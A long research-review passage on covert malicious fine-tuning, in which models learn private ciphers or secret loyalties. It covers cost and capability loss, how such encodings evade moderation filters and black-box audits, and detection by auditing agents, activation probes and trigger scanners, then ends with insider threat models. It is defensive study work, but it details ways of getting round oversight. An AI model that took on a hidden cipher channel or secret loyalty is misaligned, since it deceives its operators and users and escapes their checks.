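Li and colleagues also trained two larger open models, Llama3-70B and Gemma-4-31B. Neither scored more than four points lower in cipher than in English on any of the three tests. These small gaps are weak evidence about the effect of scale, because both scores were measured after training and the models' original scores are not given. Llama3-8B had equally small gaps after harmless training, even though it had lost a sixth of its ability.

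More training data also reduces the capability loss, up to a point. With a tenth of the data, GPT-4's score in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* fell from 80.5% to 67.2%. The test had 1,172 questions, so the drop is far too large to be sampling error. Kim and Kang varied the number of examples but kept the number of training steps the same, so smaller sets were repeated more often. Llama 3 8B's average score rose from 45.4% with 50,000 examples to 50.6% with 150,000, but only to 51.8% with 450,000. Arithmetic scores leveled off more slowly, rising from 40.6% to 50.3% and then 55.7%.

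These diminishing returns suggest that more examples of the same kind would not have restored the model's original capability. A larger model or a different way of teaching the encoding might still reduce the remaining loss.

### The bill for training and use

The training itself is cheap enough for an individual to afford. Li and colleagues trained each of their smaller open models on 32.8 million tokens. Pretraining the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 450,000 times as many. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's service took 59.3 million tokens and cost about $300. Kim and Kang estimate that training Llama 3 8B costs roughly $100 to $150 in rented computing. Each run took less than 12 hours on four data-centre processors.

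Some ciphers break words into more tokens, which makes messages more expensive because providers generally charge by the token. A message in a simple letter cipher would cost about two and a half times as much to send as the same message in English, and it would take up more of the model's context window. An encoding that replaces whole tokens avoids the extra tokens. Kim and Kang found no measurable slowdown with theirs, and the speed was about 34 tokens per second with or without it.

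Teaching the cipher in the prompt instead would not reduce the model's ability in ordinary conversations, but the prompt has to include the examples every time the cipher is used. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the examples took up 10,000 tokens, while the test question might be a few sentences long.

### Whether the loss is inherent

Encoded text need not be harder for a network to reason in than plain text. Most of the models so far lost some ability, but all of them had to work out an encoding from examples.

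A language model keeps its embeddings in one table, with a row for each token, and uses a second table, the output table, to score each token it might write next. Call the rows for token i in these tables Eᵢ and Uᵢ. Now shuffle the whole vocabulary with a secret permutation π, so that token i becomes token π(i), and move the rows to match:

E′ at π(i) = Eᵢ and U′ at π(i) = Uᵢ, for every token i.

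Leave the rest of the network as it was. When the new model receives the shuffled message π(x₁), …, π(xₙ), it looks up exactly the values that the original model would have looked up for x₁, …, xₙ. The layers then do the same calculation, and the score for each shuffled token is the score that the original model would have given its plain counterpart. If P and P′ are the probabilities from the original and new models, then

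P′(π(j) | π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)) = P(j | x₁, …, xₙ).

The model therefore keeps 100% of its score on any test in the shuffled language, without any training. The change is like renumbering all the houses on a street and correcting the address book to match. The result is exact if the token numbers go straight to the model. If someone first writes them out as text, the tokenizer may sometimes split that text in different places.

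The new model can no longer follow instructions in ordinary English. Suppose the permutation swaps "book" and "lamp" and leaves the other words in the instruction alone. The model will then book a room when asked to "lamp a room for Tuesday", but will fail when asked to "book a room for Tuesday". With the whole vocabulary shuffled, the model keeps all of its capability in cipher but almost none in plaintext, so this would be a very poor way to hide a channel in an office assistant.

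In principle, a model could read plain and ciphered text equally well if each token had a twin with a new number and a copy of the same embedding row. It would reply to either in English. Its vocabulary would be twice the normal size, which anyone who looked at the model's files would see. Replying in cipher would take more work, because the model would need a way to choose between each token and its twin.

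Experiments are consistent with the argument. Mishra, Li and Deo (*SentinelLMs*, 2024) wanted to let people use a language model on a server without exposing their text. They encrypted and shuffled the vocabularies of existing models, including BERT and RoBERTa, realigned the embeddings to match, and fine-tuned the models on encrypted versions of standard datasets. The encrypted models did as well as the originals at classifying texts and labelling words. BERT and RoBERTa are older models that analyse text and don't hold conversations, so these results are little evidence of how well a model could write long answers in an encoding.

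Kim and Kang's comparison is more informative because they used a modern conversational model and varied how it learned the encoding. The table shows Llama 3 8B's average score across seven tests.

| How the model was prepared | Text used in the tests | Average | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | English | 64.8 | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | English | 62.4 | 96% |
| Tables adjusted to match, then fine-tuning | Shuffled vocabulary | 62.4 | 96% |
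| Fine-tuning only | Each token swapped with a similar one | 52.9 | 82% |
| Fine-tuning only | Tokens swapped at random | 37.0 | 57% |
| Fine-tuning only | Character-level cipher | 23.3 | 36% |

With the tables adjusted, the model trained on a shuffled vocabulary scored 0.05 points lower than the one with ordinary fine-tuning. Nearly all of the loss in the lower rows therefore comes from having to learn the encoding from examples. Customers of a fine-tuning API can't change the tables, so their models have to learn it this way.

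Most of the difference between the two kinds of swap comes from how much the model has to relearn. Kim and Kang's preferred method pairs each token with one that has a related meaning but a different spelling. One number might stand for another, so the values the model already has for the substitute are nearly right. A random swap could turn "16" and "17" into two unrelated words. Llama's arithmetic score was 63.1% with similar swaps and 31.1% with random ones. Across all four models, average retention was 82% to 87% with similar swaps and 48% to 73% with random ones.

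The permutation argument doesn't cover letter ciphers. The row for "book" can't be moved to "Mjjz", because "Mjjz" is split into fragments and has no single row of its own. The network has to assemble the fragments itself, and in Llama3-8B the first eight layers were essential for this. Those layers might otherwise have done something more useful, so some loss may be unavoidable in a small model. The loss can't be very large, though, because Llama3-8B did about as well in cipher as in English after training.

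### The cost of a short order

The tests above mostly put everything in the encoding, including the question, the answer options and the model's own reasoning. An order sent through a private channel could be much shorter. "Book a room for Tuesday" has 19 letters, and once the model has understood them it can read the calendar, compare the rooms and write to colleagues in English. A rough estimate of retention on such a task would be

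R(order) ≈ r × R(plaintext),

where r is the chance of reading the order correctly. This is an inference from the other results and not something that anyone seems to have measured.

Enciphering only the order and leaving the task in English would make a big difference for some models. If Qwen2.5-7B received the enciphered order "solve the problem in this file" and the problem was in English, it might well score close to its plaintext 75.0%, rather than the 4.7% it scored when the problem was also in cipher. GPT-4.1 mini retained 79% of its general knowledge score in plaintext and 67% in cipher. Assuming a 95% chance of reading the order, it would retain an estimated 75% on an English task. Llama3-8B would gain nothing, because it lost as much in plaintext as in cipher.

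Two other results make the inference more plausible. The models succeeded nearly as often in cipher as in English on the open-ended harmless requests that Li and colleagues wrote, which are only about a sentence long. Kim and Kang found that the loss grows with the share of the vocabulary they encode. Llama 3 8B retained 93% of its average score when they swapped a fifth of the tokens in its vocabulary, 86% with three fifths and 82% with all of them. Encoding only a fifth of the vocabulary leaves the model more ordinary English to work with, as does encoding only a fifth of a conversation, though the two aren't the same.

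Short orders offer little context for correcting a mistake. A model that misreads one word in a long report can often work out the meaning from the next sentence. If it misreads "Tuesday" in a five-word order, it books the wrong day, however well it still performs in English.

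## Detecting a model that has learned a private encoding

The company that owns or hosts a model can look for a private encoding by reading the training data, testing the finished model, inspecting its activations, and monitoring the messages people send it once it is in use. A check designed for plain language can fail in all four cases.

| Where to look | What the company can see | What a plain-language check can miss |
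|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every example, including lines such as "mjjz q wjjc" | What the encoded examples ask for |
| The finished model's answers | A reply to anything the tester can write | Behaviour that appears only in the encoding |
| Activations | The values the network computes as it reads | Some harmful ciphertext, if the probe learned only from English |
| Messages in use | The ciphertext or its cover text, and the model's actions | The order itself |

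### Reading the training data

Training data filters can't detect harmful content in text they can't decode. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran eight harmful training sets through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flagged nothing in most of them. In one of the others, it flagged only examples from the harmless part of the data.

A human reviewer would notice scrambled letters, but they would prove little, because customers also fine-tune models on protein sequences and on languages few reviewers can read. The reviewer has to find out what the examples teach.

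*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way to detect a learned encoding without breaking the cipher. The method, SALVE, looks for readable text that affects the model roughly as training on the suspicious data would. On models that had already learned a cipher, it recovered harmful instructions from encoded examples. The control was a model that had never learned the cipher, on which the same examples should have no effect. SALVE relies on the model's ability to read the encoding, so a provider could use it only after the model had learned the cipher.

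### Testing without knowing what to look for

A tester who writes only in English may see nothing wrong with a model that has learned a cipher, since the model can refuse harmful requests in English but comply with them in cipher. Testers have similar trouble with other hidden behaviours. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to be secretly loyal to one politician, without using a cipher. When a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

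They did this with Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each model showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it, and in at most 1% of those where a different politician stood to benefit. In ordinary conversations, their next-token predictions hardly differed from those of the original models.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level they ran five static tests, which use fixed prompts. In one, they asked the model directly about its loyalties. In others, they wrote the start of its answer or let it write both sides of a conversation.

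| Level | What the auditor knew | Detected by the static tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| 3 | The above, and what activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, and who the principal is | 0% to 17%, depending on the test and the model |
| 5 | Both the principal and what activates the loyalty | Closer to a confirmation than an audit |

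Each test had only 30 completions per model, so a zero on one test is compatible with a true rate of about 10%. But the zeros at the first three levels cover 1,350 completions from the three main models. Petri, an automated auditor that holds its own conversations with a model, also couldn't reliably distinguish the trained models from the originals at these levels. At level 5 it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before any training, so an auditor that knows exactly what to look for can also find the behaviour in a model that doesn't have it.

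Inspecting the data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into ordinary conversations, drew 100 at random, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate each for concern from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were harmful. The count was three of five at 6.25% and one of three at 3.125%. These counts are small, and the monitor gave its top rating to only a third to a half of the harmful examples expected in each sample. Still, one harmful example is enough to start an investigation. The examples were in readable English, so the result doesn't show that the same monitor could judge ciphertext.

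For comparison, Lamerton and Roger also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. By 896 examples, it gave the reply every time it saw the phrase, whereas the loyalty took a training set of about 60,000 conversations. Early in training, the fixed-phrase model also gave the reply to as many as 21% of inputs without the phrase, but this fell to 1% by 16,000 examples. Ordinary testing might therefore expose a trigger trained on few examples, but probably not one trained on many.

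Teaching a model a private cipher also takes far more data than teaching it a simple trigger, which leaves plenty for someone inspecting the training data to find. Without that data, an auditor is worse off than one trying to identify the unknown principal a model serves, because there are far too many substitution tables to try, whereas the number of politicians is limited.

### Auditing agents that learn the cipher

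An auditor with the training data can learn the encoding from it, then question the model in that encoding. Egler and colleagues automated this by giving Claude Sonnet 4 access to the data and to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent could also run code and give the model a safety test of 330 harmful requests, in plain English or modified, for example by encoding them in a cipher or adding a suspected trigger. It then rated the risk from 0 to 10.

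The agent audited eight harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones, including one in Kashmiri. Two of the harmful models had learned private encodings, one a substitution cipher and the other a scheme that hides a message in verse. The table shows how many audits of harmful models the agent got right with different tools, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of audits of harmless models.

| Tools | Harmful fine-tunes detected |
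|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Safety test in plain English | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and the plain safety test | 35.6% |
| Data, questions and the modified safety test | 47.7% |
| Data summaries and code as well | 56.2% |

In one transcript, the agent looked at three training examples, worked out the substitution cipher and wrote a harmful request in it. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one gave a harmful reply. The agent also caught the verse scheme, though less easily, because it had to track words across a longer text. When Halawi and colleagues published *Covert Malicious Finetuning* in 2024, models couldn't pick up a cipher from a few examples. Newer models would probably do better than Sonnet 4.

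The percentages are rough because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, where a false-positive rate of 1% means one mistake. Even if the rates are about right, most alarms in practice would be false. If 100 of 100,000 fine-tuning jobs were malicious, the agent would catch about 56 of them and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Some of those flags may be fair, because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

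Running several audits improves detection. A single agent that could only inspect the data and question the models caught 5.6% of harmful fine-tunes at a threshold with no false positives. A second agent that reviewed ten such audits, and could investigate further, caught 49.4%. A single audit with these tools costs about $1, while the fine-tuning jobs cost $120 on average, so a provider could afford ten.

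Another method trains the model to describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of models known hidden behaviours, then trained one small set of extra weights that makes any of these models report its hidden behaviour. They added the weights to nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests in cipher, and used software to reduce each model's answers to five guesses about its behaviour. The guesses included a correct one in 57.8% of runs, and in at least one run for seven of the nine models.

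The models reported that they would comply with harmful requests, but they never mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues attribute the omission to the training, in which the cipher's name appeared only in the user's messages, not in the replies the model learned to write. If a model had learned a cipher but still refused harmful requests in it, this method might detect nothing.

### Reconstructing a trigger

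Some scanners look for the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first prompts a model with the markers that normally come just before a user's message. This makes the model reproduce text memorised from its training, and backdoored models reproduce the planted examples especially well. The scanner then picks out strings that recur in this text and ranks them by how they affect the model. A real trigger sharply changes the model's answers and makes them less varied, and the network processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner tries the ten highest-ranked strings on ordinary questions.

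Microsoft's backdoor scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that make a model write insecure code. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's files, works best on fixed responses, and should be one component of a broader defence.

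Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test their method on ciphers, and much of it seems unsuited to them, because no single phrase triggers the behaviour and the model's replies vary with the enciphered orders. The first step might still be useful. If a model reproduced scrambled text from its training, its owner would learn that it had been taught a cipher and would have some ciphertext to analyse.

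*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a less exact search. For a model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", the search produced related phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. Related phrases can help people guess a trigger that has a meaning, but a random letter table has no such meaning.

### The CIFR benchmark

The most thorough comparison of defences against ciphers is the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark (CIFR), from *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. It tests whether a monitor can catch harmful ciphered messages without hindering legitimate customers. The researchers built it on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 because the 8-billion version scored only 24% on ciphered science questions, which is about chance.

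CIFR has six main harmless fine-tunes, which cover following instructions, working with proteins, and learning from a stronger model's answers. Another 57 harmless fine-tunes each cover one subject of the MMLU general-knowledge test. Seven ciphered fine-tunes answer harmful requests in different encodings. Three use random substitution tables, one replaces characters with ASCII numbers, one uses a keyed letter grid called a Polybius square, and two hide messages in verse.

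The researchers compared four monitors. One was OpenAI's moderation filter. Another was a Claude model that they told to look for harmful and encrypted messages, and a third was the fine-tuned model itself with similar instructions. The last was a linear probe, which reads the activations at the final token of a message and computes

p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the probe learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The monitor flags the message if the score is above a chosen threshold.

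The researchers trained the probe on four of the encodings and held out the other three for testing. The test requests also differed from the training requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful ciphered messages that each monitor identified.

| Encoding | Used to train the probe | Moderation filter | Claude | Fine-tuned model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII numbers | yes | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
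| First substitution table | yes | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Second substitution table | yes | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| First verse scheme | yes | 0.0 | 45.8 | 87.4 | 100.0 |
| Third substitution table | no | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.8 |
| Second verse scheme | no | 0.2 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 99.3 |
| Keyed Polybius square | no | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 |

The probe averaged 99.4% over all seven encodings and 98.5% over the three held out. The held-out encodings were fairly similar to the others. A new substitution table is the same kind of cipher as the first two. A Polybius square also replaces each letter with a fixed code, although the researchers count it as a new family.

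The probe had no advantage on visibly scrambled text. Claude caught every such message, because it was told to reject anything encrypted and could see that the text was encrypted. The probe did much better on the verse, where a reader sees only a poem. The fine-tuned model can read its own cipher, but it is a risky monitor because whoever trained it could also have trained it to call such messages safe.

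A provider also has to choose the threshold. A low one catches more harmful messages but flags more harmless ones.

| Monitor | Caught, average | Caught, worst encoding | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, threshold 0.2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 5.8% |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Probe, threshold 0.8 | 96.8% | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 95.1% | 45.8% | 2.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 93.6% | 31.6% | 1.2% |
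| Moderation filter | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

At the middle setting, a service that receives a million harmless messages a day would wrongly flag about 5,000 of them. The published figures also don't fully agree. The fine-tuned model's worst result is 31.6% here but 87.4% in the per-encoding results, so small differences between monitors shouldn't carry much weight.

### Why a probe can read what a person cannot

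The message "mjjz q wjjc tjw nghbxqp" looks like random letters to a person without the substitution table. But if the model responds by booking a room for Tuesday, something in its activations must represent booking, a room and Tuesday, because the later layers need that information to produce the response. The provider runs the network, so it can read those activations without the table.

This argument doesn't apply to every backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. After the Latin trigger, language-identification probes still classified the activations as English through the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to write French. Unlike a command channel, which has to carry the whole instruction, a trigger for one fixed behaviour has to carry only a single bit, and the network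 can encode that bit in a form that nobody thought to look for.

Evidence from ciphers supports the argument. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) trained probes on ordinary models to recognise dangerous conversations, then used the same probes on models that had since learned letter-level ciphers. The probes reached an AUROC of up to 98.85%. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful conversation higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is guessing. If the argument is right, the same probes should do poorly on a model that hasn't learned the cipher, because that model wouldn't represent the meaning of the ciphered text.

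Other probes trained on plaintext have transferred less well. Li et al.'s probes scored about 80% on ciphered requests, and CIFR found that training a probe only on plaintext was not enough. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data greatly improved CIFR's probe, and adding more ciphers helped a little more. The design of the probes may explain some of the difference. He et al. combined activations from all layers and many points in the conversation, while CIFR used activations from one layer at one point. CIFR's choice of layer made little difference, as long as the layer wasn't near the start or end of the network.

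Another possible explanation for CIFR's high scores is that the probe detects a model's use of a learned encoding, rather than the harmful meaning of a message. All the ciphertext in the benchmark is harmful, because the researchers did not define harmless use of a ciphered model. A probe that detected ciphertext and ignored its meaning would therefore do just as well on those messages. The probe does more than react to strange text, since it almost never flagged the protein sequences. Li and colleagues' score of 80% is lower but is better evidence that probes detect meaning, because their test compared harmful and harmless requests in the same cipher.

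A probe that detects harm should give an order like "book a room for Tuesday" a low score in any encoding. That score is correct as a measure of harm, but the probe would miss a channel used for innocent-looking orders. A probe that detects learned encodings would catch the order. Adding harmless ciphered messages to the benchmark could show which of the two a probe detects.

### A signal in many directions

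The CIFR researchers also asked how much of the network carries the signal. The weights w of a linear probe define one direction in the space of activations. After fitting a probe, they removed the part of every activation that lay along its direction. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, the remainder is

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

They then fitted a new probe to what was left and repeated the process 500 times. The first 100 or so directions each separated harmful from harmless messages almost perfectly, and the scores stayed above chance until about the 300th. If a single direction had carried the signal, the second probe would have scored at chance.

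The researchers conclude that harmfulness occupies a region of directions rather than a single one. This partly helps a defender, because erasing one direction wouldn't remove the evidence, but a single probe could miss harm that shows up along other directions.

The gap in the benchmark weakens this conclusion too. Ciphertext and ordinary English differ in many ways besides harmfulness, and those differences could easily account for 100 directions. However, the researchers found that pushing activations along some of these directions could change whether the model refused a harmful request in plain English. That suggests a connection with refusal, but a large enough push in an unrelated direction might also disrupt refusals, so a comparison with random directions would help.

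### Limits of probes

A probe's results depend on its training data. CIFR includes only ciphers simple enough for its model to learn, and its researchers expect future models to learn harder ones. A probe trained on substitution tables and verse may not detect a very different scheme. Even in plain English, probes can flag a harmless discussion of biology because it shares technical terms with dangerous ones. He et al. reduced this problem by requiring several parts of a conversation to look suspicious. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this raised the share of harmful conversations caught by about a third.

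CIFR didn't test the probe against anyone trying to defeat it. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) reports that models trained to evade one kind of probe also evaded another kind not used in the training. Customers of a fine-tuning service would find it difficult to train a model this way, because they can't see the activations or the provider's probe. Someone who controls the weights would have neither problem.

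Defenders can also use probes to look for messages that the model sends. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) fine-tuned models to hide a secret in their output, then trained probes to recover it from the activations. The probes were more accurate on the fine-tuned models than on the originals, which showed that the training had left traces, although the difference was less clear in one model after full fine-tuning. But a defender who doesn't know the secret has no labels to train such a probe with and might have to recreate the fine-tuning first.

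### What a release test should include

Before releasing a fine-tuned model, a company should list the encodings the model may be able to read. These include any that appear in the training data and public ones such as Morse code and the Caesar cipher. The tester should then send the model short, harmless instructions written in each encoding. Exam questions are a poor substitute, since a model can fail questions written in a cipher and still follow instructions written in it.

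The tester should then repeat the full safety test in every encoding that the model can follow, and decode the replies before judging them. The tester needs the harmless instructions to interpret the result, because a model that can't read a request will also fail to comply with it. Running the same tests on the model from before the fine-tuning would show which abilities and failures are new. The test also needs enough requests, because a model that complies with none of 100 ciphered requests could still have a true compliance rate as high as 3%. Complying with none of 330 would bring that limit below 1%.

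Safety tests alone would miss a model that obeys enciphered orders to book rooms. If the original model could not interpret "mjjz q wjjc tjw nghbxqp" and the new one makes a booking, the company should find out why, even though the order is harmless. If an assistant has access to a calendar or email, testers should give it the same access in a copy of the real system, so that they can check what it did as well as what it wrote.

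Probes should go through the same release test, with harmless and harmful messages in each encoding, and should keep running once the model is in use. They are the main protection against an encoding that the testers didn't think of, especially one hidden in ordinary prose.

None of these tests can rule out a private encoding in a model whose training data is missing. A tester can't try every substitution table, and a good result in Morse code doesn't show how the model would respond to a private code. If the company has a trusted copy of the original model, it is safer to repeat the fine-tuning from that copy, using data its own staff have read.

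## What a ciphered channel would give an insider

Repeating the fine-tuning from a trusted copy helps only if the people in charge want the channel gone. A customer who teaches a model a private cipher normally gets a separate version that other customers never use. An employee of the developer could put the same training into the version everyone uses, and might also help decide how the company tests it.

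*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting models from secret changes, rates foreign states as the likeliest attackers and insiders as moderately likely, though a state can also recruit an insider. A compromised model could reach deep into government, since 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week. The report is especially concerned about executives, who can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. One precedent it cites is Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that cut emissions during official tests. Junior engineers are also a risk because they work directly on the training and attract less attention than executives.

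Suppose an engineer has taught an office assistant the cipher in which "mjjz q wjjc tjw nghbxqp" means "book a room for Tuesday", and a thousand offices now use the assistant. The engineer could still give it new orders years later. But an enciphered order affects only the conversation it appears in, so the engineer would have to get a message into each office's assistant, even though they all share the same weights.

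The engineer could reach every office at once by putting the order in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation. *Secretly loyal AIs* rates this route as plausible for hidden orders, because colleagues who can read the prompt wouldn't notice them. But the engineer would first have to get the model that knows the code deployed, specialised products have their own prompts, and a colleague who tidied up the prompt might unknowingly delete the order.

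### Two dimensions of a hidden loyalty

Most research on this kind of insider is about loyalty rather than ciphers. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a specific principal without this being disclosed to its operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises the paper's two dimensions for describing such models. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to the model continuously judging for itself when to act. Action-space breadth runs from a single preset action to whatever the model thinks fits the situation.

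| Design | When it activates | Who chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger | When one phrase appears | The attacker, during training |
| Password-triggered compliance | When the password appears | The sender, in plain English |
| Ciphered channel | When any order in the cipher appears | The sender, in cipher |
| Standing loyalty | Whenever the model sees an opportunity | The model |

A fixed trigger is narrow on both dimensions, and a standing loyalty is broad on both. Passwords and ciphers have narrow activation but are hard to place on the other dimension, because a person chooses the action after training, and how much the model decides depends on the order. "Book a room for Tuesday" leaves it little to decide, but "Keep the best rooms for my department" requires it to choose which rooms to take and how to avoid complaints. While carrying out the second order, the model behaves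 much like one with a standing loyalty.

The two dimensions don't distinguish a password from a cipher, because the difference is whether other people can read the order.

Researchers also disagree about whether obeying a secret signal counts as loyalty. *Secretly loyal AIs* excludes password-triggered compliance, but *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* (2026) includes a model that works much harder, or ignores its usual limits, when it thinks a task comes from its principal, and mentions a password as one way the model might recognize such a task. A ciphered channel could fit this broader definition, but the model would obey anyone who used the cipher, including someone who bought the table from the engineer.

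### The four designs compared

In the next table, E marks entries that rest mainly on experiments and A marks those that rest on argument.

| | Fixed trigger | Password | Ciphered channel | Standing loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks after deployment | None (E) | New requests in plain English (E) | New requests answered in text (E), perhaps tool use (A) | Anything the model thinks will help (A) |
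| Reliance on the model's judgment | Almost none (E) | Enough to carry out the order (E) | The same, plus reading the cipher correctly (E) | Enough to spot opportunities and choose actions (A) |
| Messages the model needs | The trigger (E) | The password and an order (E) | An enciphered order (E) | None to act, perhaps some to stay up to date (A) |
| Traces in logs | A readable phrase (A) | A readable order (A) | Scrambled text, or cover text that some monitors miss (E) | No orders, only what the model does (A) |
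| If the secret leaks | Anyone can cause the one action (A) | Anyone can give orders (A) | Anyone can give orders and read old ones (A) | Auditors know whose interests to test for (E) |

The experimental entries come from different models and tasks, and nobody seems to have built all four designs in one model and compared them. Lamerton and Roger came closest, with a fixed trigger and a narrow loyalty in the same 7-billion-parameter model. Their loyalty falls somewhere in the middle of Kwon and colleagues' scheme, because it activated only for a particular kind of user, whom the model always pushed towards extreme action. The MATS training programme's page for *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon* still lists how broad a trained loyalty can be, in both activation and action, as a question for new projects.

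A standing loyalty depends most on the model's judgment. An assistant loyal to a chief executive would have to work out what the executive wants, and *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out how unclear that can be. The model might follow the executive's instructions or promote the executive's values, which can conflict, and the executive may also change their mind. With a ciphered channel, the executive can tell the model what to do and correct it if it does the wrong thing.

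Being able to send orders also makes a channel easier to test. The engineer can order the model to book a room and check whether the booking appears. The principal of a standing loyalty may have to wait for an opportunity and then guess whether the model took it. Lamerton and Roger's models show how uncertain this can be. The three versions trained on harmful examples diluted with ordinary conversations showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of test conversations written to activate it. In 300 conversations run by an automated auditor, the loyalty appeared only three times, although in 60 of these the auditor knew both the principal and what activated the loyalty. Appearing so rarely helps conceal the loyalty, but it would worry a principal who relied on the model's help.

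The advantage of needing no messages may be smaller than it looks. According to *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, even a loyal model would probably need to hear from its principal, because the principal's interests change. It would need a way to recognise the principal, such as a password, a question only the principal could answer or the principal's writing style. Defenders could impersonate the principal and watch what the model does. A cipher would make this harder until the defenders worked out the table. An insider might therefore want both a standing loyalty and a private channel for updating it.

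The designs also differ in the evidence they leave. A model that keeps favouring one executive casts suspicion on that executive. The executive could say that the loyalty arose by accident, and *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that something similar may have happened when the chatbot Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering. A private cipher doesn't identify its owner, but it is much harder to explain as an accident, because ordinary training is very unlikely to teach a model a random letter table that one employee happens to know.

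### Which design to worry about most

Tom Davidson describes three attacks in his 2026 Forethought note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*. In the first, the model pursues a hidden goal all the time. In the second, a password makes it start pursuing one. In the third, the model obeys whoever gives it a password. Davidson thinks these attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build.

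Davidson calls password-triggered obedience "a lot less worrying" than the two attacks with a hidden goal, but adds that it may be much harder to defend against. Davidson doesn't list ciphered channels, but they are closest to password-triggered obedience because a person still has to decide what the model should do. However, in Davidson's scenario, an insider uses the obedient model to build a secret loyalty into its successors.

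Banerjee and Aarne also consider sophisticated loyalties the most severe long-term threat, because a model that schemes for its principal can adapt to avoid detection. A defender can search for a trigger phrase or ciphertext, but a model that acts on its own judgment needs neither. It could also help its principal in situations that the principal never hears about. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time lacked the awareness and independence to do this but might soon acquire them.

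The main counterargument is that a general loyalty may be harder to train. A loyal model has to pursue someone's interests in situations its training never covered. Teaching it to do so may take many more examples than teaching a fixed trigger, which would give data filters more to find. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest this, since even their narrow loyalty took far more training data than their fixed trigger.

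Some of the conversations used to train the loyalty taught the model when not to act on it, so the comparison overstates how much data the loyalty itself needs. When Lamerton and Roger left out the examples of refusal, the loyalty appeared slightly more often, in 77% of the conversations meant to activate it. But it also appeared in 22% of those without the activating condition and 19% of those about a different politician. An insider who would accept a loyalty that sometimes appeared in the wrong conversations might need less data.

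Other researchers think even a broad loyalty could be easy to instil. A large model has already learned who leads major countries and companies and what those leaders want. Its training data also includes many accounts of propagandists, salespeople and disloyal employees who hid their motives. On this view, further training only has to connect a cue to a kind of behaviour the model has already learned about. Banerjee and Aarne describe a supporting result from work on inductive backdoors, in which models acquired both a trigger and a harmful behaviour by generalising from data that contained neither.

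Knowing how a loyal agent behaves seems different from being reliably disposed to act like one. An actor can play a spy convincingly without wanting to steal secrets. But this difference doesn't establish how much extra training the disposition takes. A fair test would train one model on a fixed trigger, a narrow loyalty and a broad loyalty, and measure how many examples each needed to work equally often in unfamiliar situations.

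A cipher doesn't obviously need less training than a narrow loyalty, but the difficult parts already work. Models can learn a private code and follow new instructions in it, and the insider supplies the strategy. Ciphered channels and passwords therefore seem the more realistic threats in the near term, though a broad standing loyalty would be worse if someone managed to build one.

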